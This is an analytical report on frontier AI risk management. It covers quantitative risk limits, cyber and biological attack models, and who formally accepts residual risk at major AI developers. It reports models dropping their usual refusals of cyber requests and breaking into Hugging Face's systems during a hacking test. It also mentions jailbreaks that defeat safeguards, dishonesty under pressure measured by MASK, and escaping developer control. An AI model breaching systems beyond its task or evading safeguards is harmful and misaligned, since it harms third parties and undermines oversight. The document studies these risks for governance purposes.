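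*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, would give risk limits a more direct role by having each developer state a risk tolerance as probability times severity over a given period. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer could instead describe a harmful event and limit its probability. The paper's illustrative limit, very lax by aviation standards, is "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

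They then translate the tolerance into two measurable numbers. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they stop. Once a developer has fixed the tolerance and the level of danger, those two values determine how strong the safeguards must be.

In the invented example, the risk without safeguards is 0.1 events a year. If the tolerance is 0.001, the safeguards may let through at most 1% of attackers, so the current 5% is too high. If the next model would be decisive in 30% of attempts instead of 10%, the risk without safeguards would rise to 0.3 events a year, and the safeguards could let through only about 0.33% of attackers. A developer can do this calculation before training the model, while there is still time to build the safeguards.

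The answer also depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they say it is unclear whether the baseline should include other companies' models. Suppose a rival's model could have given the same help in 80% of the cases where the developer's model was decisive. Leaving those cases out reduces the 0.1 to 0.02 and the result from 0.005 to 0.001, which meets the tolerance even though the model and its safeguards are no safer. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use inconsistent baselines, so their figures would not be comparable even if they published them.

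### Quantitative models of cyberattacks

Cybercrime leaves financial records, which makes it easier to model than most AI risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to attacks on power grids by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

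In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies through flaws in their web applications, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues assume that, in a world with little or no AI, 10 groups each make 200 attacks a year. To succeed, an attack must get through nine uncertain steps, such as breaking in (60%), running hostile code (50%) and gaining higher privileges (70%). Multiplying all nine probabilities gives an attack a 6.4% chance of success.

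A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only around 30% of victims pay a ransom. The total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

They checked this result against actual ransom payments. If other criminals in the same business earned about as much per person, ransoms worldwide would total roughly $600 million a year. Payments in 2024 were $813 million, so the baseline is at least plausible. But the ranges for the individual steps are wide. The share of attacks that succeed is about 0.1% with every step at the low end of its range and about 43% with every step at the high end.

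No comparable data connect an AI's test scores to crime, so Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect. The experts judged how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. After discussing their answers, they gave new ones. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values from the ranges many times to find the spread of the total.

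This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. These simulated experts gave the following estimates of annual losses from ransomware:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores as of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
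| Solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The closeness of the $103 million to the $102 million without AI does not show that AI made no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying central estimates, while the $103 million is the peak of a distribution with a long upper tail. The top of the range in the first row is about 200 times the bottom. Models have improved so much since October 2025 that the second row is probably the better guide to the present.

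The real uncertainty is even wider, because the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities but differed about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower.

Simulated experts also tend to agree with each other too much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. A narrow range of estimates from simulated experts is therefore weak evidence that the risk is known.

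The ransomware figures estimate risk without safeguards on the AI, not residual risk, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to it. They left safeguards out because, they argue, determined attackers could still jailbreak frontier models, and they suggest adding them as another factor once safeguards improve. They also left out most of what defenders might do with AI. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

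In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, UC Berkeley researchers Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose similar methods for setting limits. Like Murray and colleagues, they use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, and they take phishing as an example. If a new test shows that a model writes more convincing phishing emails, an analyst can update that part of the network and see how the overall risk changes.

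### Estimates for biological attacks

Biological attacks are harder to model because large ones are rare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same kind of formula, multiplying the yearly number of attacks by the chance of completing every step and by the casualties per successful attack. But for biology it models only the chance of success and gives no values for the other two factors.

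Its model shows why good information may not be enough for an attacker. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting the right instructions from 20% to 80%, but the chance of carrying them out in a laboratory stays at 1%. The chance of doing both rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, which is four times as high but still small. It would rise much further if AI also helped with the laboratory work.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) divides an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment. Its score is meant to resemble the expected casualties per incident. That score does not measure how often incidents happen, so Kim and Potluri also propose a cumulative score.

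Another approach is to ask people for the overall probability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

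Forecasters could later compare their predictions with the results of a laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, predicted the results better than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together after they saw each other's.

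The forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory skill, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This is reasonable, because an attacker also needs materials, money and a way to avoid the police. But while a trial can test laboratory skill, nobody can check the outbreak forecasts in the same way.

### The numerical limits that xAI adopted

Developers have put numbers on severity more readily than on probability. OpenAI gives figures for severe harm but sets no limit on its probability. xAI, which makes the Grok models, did the same in its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025), which focused on a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage but did not define "non-trivial".

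Unusually, xAI also had two numerical criteria for releasing a model. For misuse, it required "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries", measured on an internal set of questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

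xAI called these limits "risk acceptance criteria", but they limit test scores. An answer rate of 1 in 20 looks like the 0.05 in the invented example, yet it measures something else. The 0.05 is the share of attackers who eventually get the help they need, while xAI's rate is the share of test questions that the model answers.

The same answer rate can correspond to very different levels of risk. If each question had an independent 5% chance of being answered, an attacker who needed only one answer and tried 50 times would succeed 92% of the time. An attacker who needed five different answers and had one try at each would succeed about 3 times in 10 million. Even if testers knew what share of attackers succeed, they would still need to know how many people attack and how much the answers help them. A weak model and a very capable one could have the same answer rate, though only the capable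 one could help anyone make a weapon.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the same system can look safe when the probability of harm is given per interaction and dangerous when it is given per year. If one conversation in a billion leads to serious harm, a service with 2 billion conversations a week would cause about 100 such cases a year.

The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes xAI for not specifying whether testers measured the answer rate with or without jailbreaks. This matters because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still answer when a known jailbreak is used. The limit on dishonesty is even harder to connect to any danger. A model that lies under pressure 49% of the time would pass, and the score doesn't show whether it would try to escape its developer's control.

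xAI also made an exception that its rule did not mention. For Grok Code Fast 1, it argued that the MASK results raised no serious concern because people would use the model mainly for coding. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the criterion had no exemption for coding models. The criterion was clear enough for an outsider to notice the departure from it, which is a real advantage of numbers, even poor ones.

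xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published at the end of December, still included both limits, but the 2026 version, which took effect on 30 June, has neither. The new version borrows terms from the EU's code of practice. It has xAI estimate the probability and severity of harm, then review risk tiers, add "appropriate safety margins" and make an overall judgment.

The new version is closer to what risk managers mean by residual risk. But xAI does not give the tiers or margins as numbers, so outsiders can no longer tell whether a model has passed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly criticizes the updated frameworks of five companies, including xAI, for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds.

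### The arguments for and against numbers

The lack of past catastrophes makes these risks hard to insure, and it is probably also the best argument against estimating them numerically. There is no base rate, and we would learn little from a decade without an event. At 0.005 events a year, the chance of such a decade is about 95%. At ten times that rate, it is still 61%. A decade without an event would be surprising only at the very top of the range, 0.4 events a year, where the chance is about 2%.

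Attackers also adapt. They look for gaps in a model's safeguards and share what they find, so the safeguards' failure rate is less stable than a pump's. If someone posts a jailbreak that works for everyone, the 0.05 in the example rises to nearly 1, and the yearly rate rises from 0.005 to nearly 0.1 until the developer fixes the gap. An estimate made at release could therefore be out of date within a week.

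Precise figures can also give false confidence. Murray and colleagues give the most likely ransomware loss to a hundredth of a cent, alongside a range whose upper end is 200 times its lower end. They explain the uncertainty at length, but people often quote a figure in a headline or board paper without its range.

A company that must keep its risk below a limit also has a reason to underestimate that risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that a different assessor judge each step of an attack. A biologist who estimates only the chance of growing a pathogen, for example, cannot easily adjust the final result to suit the company.

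According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), multiplying probability by severity no longer helps if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, because the severity appears infinite. Any chance above zero would then give an infinite risk, with or without good safeguards. Campos and colleagues' alternative avoids this by describing the catastrophe and setting a limit on its probability. The developer must still estimate a tiny probability, but doesn't have to put a value on human extinction.

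Defenders of numbers reply that a developer that calls its residual risk "low" has already guessed, at least roughly, how many people will attack, how often they will succeed and how bad the result would be. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that a company necessarily accepts some level of risk when it decides whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that developers without a stated risk tolerance define acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards they choose, which makes that definition hard for outsiders to examine.

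Numbers also help people see where they disagree. Because Anthropic gave a figure for catastrophes with new weapons, Mowshowitz could argue that it was too low. Murray and colleagues publish their estimates partly for this reason. If two experts disagree about the total, they can compare their inputs and may find that they differ only on the number of attackers.

The objections are convincing against using a single figure alone to decide a release, but much less convincing against giving a range and showing its inputs. If each of the four inputs in the invented example is uncertain by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the range runs from about 0.0006 to 0.045 events a year. With a tolerance of 0.001, the developer could not honestly claim to be within it, but it could see that red-teaming would reduce the uncertainty in only one of the inputs.

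Better data on the number of attackers would have to come largely from governments. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious groups. A developer working alone can therefore estimate how well its safeguards work, but needs a government's help to estimate the residual risk.

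## Who formally accepts the residual risk?

Once a developer has estimated the residual risk, someone has to decide whether to go ahead. In the bank's register, the head of retail lending accepted the remaining risk on 1 March and set a review for six months later. US government agencies have made such decisions about computer systems and weapons for decades, and their rules are a good guide to what a formal acceptance contains.

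### Federal computer systems

Before a US federal agency puts a computer system into service, a senior official must authorise it. NIST describes the procedure in SP 800-37, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, last revised in 2018. Government policy requires federal agencies to follow this framework, which is separate from the AI RMF despite the similar name.

The team responsible for the system gives the authorising official a plan of the controls, a report from the assessors who tested them, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official judges the risk of running the system and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is, the official signs an authorisation with terms and conditions and an end date. An agency that monitors the system continuously can replace the end date with regular reviews. If the risk is too high and nobody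 can reduce it quickly, the official refuses. The official can also withdraw an authorisation later, for example if staff break its conditions.

Authorising officials can delegate most of this work to a deputy, but they must decide whether to accept the risk and sign the decision themselves. A contractor cannot hold the post. Officials are rarely neutral, because they usually control the system's budget or run the programme that needs it. Most of the independence comes from the assessors, who must come from outside the team when a failure could do serious harm.

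The procedure works only if a missing signature has consequences. In November 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, reported that 11 of its major systems were running without a valid authorisation. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider shutting such systems down, but the agency kept them running. In 2015 the agency discovered that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people. The agency had been running systems at a risk that no official had currently accepted, although the expired authorisations did not themselves let the hackers in.

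### Military equipment

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's 2012 system safety standard, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a matrix turns the two ratings into a risk level. The top severity category, "catastrophic", covers hazards that could cause at least one death or $10 million in losses. Defense Department policy then determines who may accept the risk. The probabilities below are the standard's example values.

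| Risk level | Example | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| High | A catastrophic accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more | The component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole armed service |
| Serious | A catastrophic accident between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium | A catastrophic accident below 1 in a million | The programme manager |
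| Low | Damage under $100,000 with a probability below 1 in 100 | The programme manager |

Before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally concur. This representative must be of equivalent rank to the official who accepts the risk.

Acceptance must come before people are exposed to the hazard. It applies to one configuration of the equipment and one event, such as a test or entry into service. It has no fixed end date, but if accident reports later show that the risk has changed, the appropriate authority must accept the new level.

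The hypothetical AI attack from the last section, with 2,000 deaths and a probability of about 1 in 200 a year, would be a High risk under the standard if the period of exposure is one year. It would still barely qualify as High at the developer's tolerance of 1 in 1,000. Under the standard, a hazard that can kill never falls below Medium unless engineers eliminate it.

### Five marks of a formal acceptance

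SP 800-37 combines five features, and the military's rules come close to doing so:

- a named person with the authority to accept the risk
- a statement of the risk that this person is accepting
- a written decision
- conditions or an expiry date, because systems and their attackers change
- a way to revoke the decision.

The bank's short register entry has all of them, if a review at an error rate of 0.1% can end in withdrawal.

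Under GOVERN 2.3 of the NIST AI RMF, an organisation's executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems. The outcomes under the Manage function call for documentation, but none requires a particular executive to sign an acceptance of residual risk, or the acceptance to expire on a set date. Because "executive leadership" can be a dozen people, an organisation could follow GOVERN 2.3 without any one of them personally accepting the risk.

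NIST had already developed the stricter approach when it wrote the AI RMF. It probably chose a looser one because the framework is voluntary and has to suit organisations of any size, including start-ups that have nobody to act as an authorising official. That reason does not apply to frontier developers, which have executives who could take that role.

### OpenAI

Of the three main frontier developers, OpenAI states most plainly who accepts residual risk. In Appendix B of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". It defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

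OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, which leadership can approve or reject. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members to renewable one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. If the members disagree, the recommendation may therefore be the view of one person whom leadership appointed.

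The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI (2025) describes the committee, formed in May 2024, as overseeing major model releases. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member at first, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

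The committee gained a stronger formal position in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It became a committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, with the power to halt a release. In an interview with the Associated Press the following month, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted one.

OpenAI's record-keeping rules mainly cover the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The company promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not promise that the chief executive will sign an acceptance of the risk, although it does publish its reasons for major releases. Under SP 800-37, the final decision is the only document that the accepting official must sign.

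A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), partly fills this gap. OpenAI published it on 28 May to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For a model covered by EU law, it will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for acceptance has been materially undermined. It will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

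The two OpenAI frameworks use different thresholds for harm. The newer one covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, while the older Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An attack that might kill 200 people therefore needs a written justification under the newer framework but does not count as severe harm under the older one.

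OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for the decision itself. It adds only that the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU, oversee these risks for EU purposes.

Unlike the military, OpenAI does not require larger risks to be accepted by more senior people. The chief executive can designate someone else to accept any risk. The chief executive would surely want to make the decision for a model as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, but Appendix B doesn't require it.

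### Anthropic

Anthropic bases the decision to accept residual risk on its Risk Reports. Staff draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in its methods and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the draft and the criticism. Under Anthropic's policy, these two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that depend on it. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

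The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. The two executives must promptly send them the decision, the report and the internal criticism. But if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

This requirement is unusual because it makes Anthropic's executives get consent from people outside management, much as a military official must get the users' concurrence. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but it doesn't require special approval for the decision. At Anthropic, however, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy. That officer is one of the two executives who need outside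 consent, and may therefore also decide whether marginal risk has played a "major" role.

When Anthropic accepts residual risk, it does so for a group of models and for a few months at a time. It does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. If it puts an important model into internal use between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

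The cycle of three to six months works partly like an expiry date on the assessment, because Anthropic cannot rely on an old rating for long. If a report is late, the company has broken its policy, but its models stay in service. When a federal authorisation runs out, by contrast, the agency is supposed to renew it or stop using the system.

Anthropic's policy required it to report the lapse in its biological classifiers for contractors, but not to withdraw any model. Under NIST's framework, an authorising official who learned of such a lapse could have withdrawn permission to run the system until the lapse was fixed. Anthropic's policy has no procedure for revoking a particular acceptance of risk, although the board could still instruct or replace the chief executive.

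### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. In version 2 of its framework, from February 2025, it allowed general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level only after the appropriate corporate governance body judged the safety case adequate. It named three bodies that might approve the company's response to a model that had reached an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a company co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025.

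A council can bring together people who know about biology, security and law, and it prevents any single executive from approving a model alone. But it also makes responsibility harder to locate. With three possible bodies and no rule matching each to a level of risk, an outsider cannot tell in advance who will be responsible for a release.

The table compares the arrangements with the five marks. The entries for Google DeepMind use the February 2025 text.

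| | Person | Stated risk | Written decision | Conditions or expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-37 | Authorising official, who cannot delegate the decision | Yes | Signed | Terms, with an end date or regular reviews | The official can withdraw it |
| MIL-STD-882E | Depends on the risk level | Severity and probability | Yes | One configuration and event | A changed risk needs new acceptance |
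| AI RMF | "Executive leadership" | Yes, for residual risks | Risk response documented; no signature | None required for an acceptance | Means to switch the system off |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Yes, in an internal report | Advice recorded; justification for models under the newer framework | Foreseeable reasons to reconsider; no end date | The board can reverse it |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, in words | Risk Report, public with redactions | New assessment every three to six months | No specific procedure |
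| Google DeepMind | A governance body | Argued in the safety case | Safety case reviewed | Safety case updated after release; no end date | No specific procedure |

OpenAI does best on revoking acceptance, and Anthropic does best on publishing and renewing the stated risk. A developer could combine these existing practices. None of the three sets an end date for acceptance after which a model must leave service, and none requires the agreement of anyone who represents the public.

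### "Accepted" or "sufficient"

OpenAI uses the verb "accept" in both of its documents, and the newer one has a section on deciding "whether to accept residual risk". Google DeepMind asks whether the residual risk is at an "acceptable level" but does not explicitly say that anyone accepts it. Anthropic's executives approve a report in which the company explains whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits".

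The Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards when it finds that they "sufficiently minimize" a risk, while a chief executive who accepts the residual risk makes a decision about the harm that may still happen. Suppose the group finds the safeguards sufficient even though 5% of serious attackers get through, and one of them later kills 2,000 people. Investigators will look for the group's mistake, though it may not have made one. If the chief executive had signed a statement accepting one such attack every 200 years, nobody could treat the deaths as a surprise, and the chief executive would have to explain why that rate was worth bearing.

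The wording also affects who is qualified to decide. Safety researchers are the right people to judge how often a classifier fails, but they have no special expertise in how many expected deaths a product is worth. When the standard is a word like "sufficient", they can settle that second question without stating it.

OpenAI uses both ideas but doesn't make clear how they relate. On one reading, the chief executive can accept only the risk that remains after the Safety Advisory Group has found the safeguards sufficient. But leadership can reject the group's recommendations and makes "all final decisions", so a chief executive who disagreed with the group could presumably find the safeguards sufficient and accept the remaining risk. Only the board could then stop the release. This power would be less worrying if leadership had to record and publish any such disagreement, since outsiders would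 at least know when it had been used.

### The case for letting executives decide

A chief executive can see unpublished test results, security incidents and what the next model will probably be able to do, and few other people have all of this information. An outside body would need all of it to decide well, and much of it changes weekly.

Executives can also act quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was responding to a break-in by its own agents and to early evidence about Astra's hacking skills. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic also gave up sales when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public that spring.

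These cases show that executives sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. They are weaker evidence of how executives usually decide, because companies have good reason to publicise their restraint. When a chief executive accepts a risk on a doubtful argument, outsiders are much less likely to learn of it unless something goes wrong.

Responsibility is clearer when one person decides, since a committee can approve a release that no member would have approved alone. NIST and the US military, like frontier developers, let people with an interest in a project accept its risks. The government systems differ by also calling for independent assessors for more important computer systems, in NIST's case, and users' agreement for more dangerous equipment, in the military's.

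### The case against

An executive's interest in a launch can influence the decision long before anyone signs off on it. An early example is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in spring 2024. A company representative told reporters, in an account published by the Sun Journal, that the team knew the time for testing would be tight. In April, the representative and company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of the model if the tests found anything alarming. The team also rehearsed for weeks so that testers in several cities could start as soon as they had the model.

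The fallback was a sensible precaution because it gave leaders an alternative to releasing a dangerous model or missing the launch, and they agreed to it before they knew the results. But testing still had to fit around the launch. A tester with little time can find an obvious danger but miss a subtle one, and leaders won't use the fallback for a danger nobody found. The representative said top executives fully supported the team, but this is the company's own account.

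A separate objection is that nobody independent has to agree to the decision. The blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, apparently about the first version of the framework, supports the board's power to overrule the chief executive but raises the concern that the structure has no veto points. It argues that whoever can overrule a decision is in theory the one making it, but that the board can use this power only if it knows about the decision in time and feels able to act.

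OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that its board would reverse a release. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, then agreed within five days to take him back after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Reversing a single release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so directors might find it easier. But if they hear about a risk only after the launch, reversing the release can't undo the help attackers have already received.

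OpenAI has since introduced vetoes over training, but not over release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the approval process. One team member writes a report looking for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team must reply. The argument then goes to senior leaders, any one of whom can stop the run. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

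This improves on advice that leadership can ignore. A sceptical head of safety no longer has to persuade the others, and the written dissent gives them specific objections to answer. According to 卜, the Safety and Security Committee also gets access to the documents, and the senior leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the safety argument. That comes close to having a named person responsible for a written case. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice in September. It is unclear whether the chief executive could override a veto, since Appendix B still gives leadership the final decision.

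The veto holders are also colleagues. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a new vice-president in July, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. A merger can usefully bring safety staff into decisions earlier, but if the head of safety reports to a research executive, one veto holder may have to block a project that their boss wants. The military avoids this problem by getting the users' concurrence from a separate command.

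Whoever accepts a risk also depends on staff to report it. In October 2026, three former safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, sent the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They argue that their abrupt dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The letter gives one side of a dispute and doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. If they are right about the effect on colleagues, however, the chief executive and the board could both be accepting risks they know too little about.

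The power to change a safety framework matters as much as the power to apply it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, while deciding what to do about Astra. As with releases, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides whether to make them. A chief executive can therefore change a requirement they find inconvenient, unless the board intervenes.

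At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a stronger check, but it does not rule out changes timed to suit a model release. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released the first model that needed it.

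## How was residual risk handled when GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold?

OpenAI's rules for Critical models first applied to a model in August 2026, when tests of the unreleased Astra suggested that it could break into well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI had to decide whether to keep training it, whether to release it and how much risk to leave in place. It made these decisions within four weeks, under a framework it was rewriting at the time.

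### From the first warning to the release

The pauses followed a separate incident in July. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with their usual refusals of cyber requests reduced. During the test, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI then stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused some reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it made its training systems more secure.

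On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion staff had reached the night before. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

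On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads remained paused. It was moving safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. But eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the pause was only partial, because smaller-scale evaluations continued.

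OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it formally designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and, in the same announcement, judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra.

### The missing Critical standard

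When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its framework still lacked the Critical standard that the halt rule requires before development can continue. The designation links to the April 2025 framework. Neither a later version nor the missing standard can be found in OpenAI's publications up to early December 2026.

The closest thing to a standard is a passage in that designation where OpenAI sets two goals for the safeguards required for critical capabilities. The safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI provides no list of controls like the one in Appendix C for these goals, and no measure of success.

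OpenAI's later publications do not fill the gap. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes how the company currently contains models during research, tests them before internal use and protects public releases, but it does not replace the framework.

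OpenAI clearly did not make its expected update before a model became Critical. Whether it broke the halt rule is harder to say, because the Critical standard could be "specified" without being published. By late August OpenAI had set new internal requirements, and it restarted the large run only once they were in place. If OpenAI regarded those requirements as the Critical standard, it could argue that it had kept the rule for that run. But none of the announcements about Astra describes them that way, and smaller-scale training continued while OpenAI was still setting them. Read literally, the rule required OpenAI to halt development, and OpenAI only slowed it.

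In a later statement on AI policy, OpenAI describes the rule more loosely, saying that, as its framework requires, it will slow or stop work when going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". For Critical models, the framework requires a halt whenever the standard is missing, even if executives think the risk is acceptable.

A company that writes its standard after finishing a model but before releasing it may be tempted to require only what the existing safeguards already achieve. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the standard.

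### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

To count as Critical in cybersecurity, a model must either exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many hardened critical systems on its own, or carry out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor on several tests:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
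| FrontierCyber: find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: complete long attacks at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SRE-Bench: work out how programs function without their source code, in four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: exploit software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

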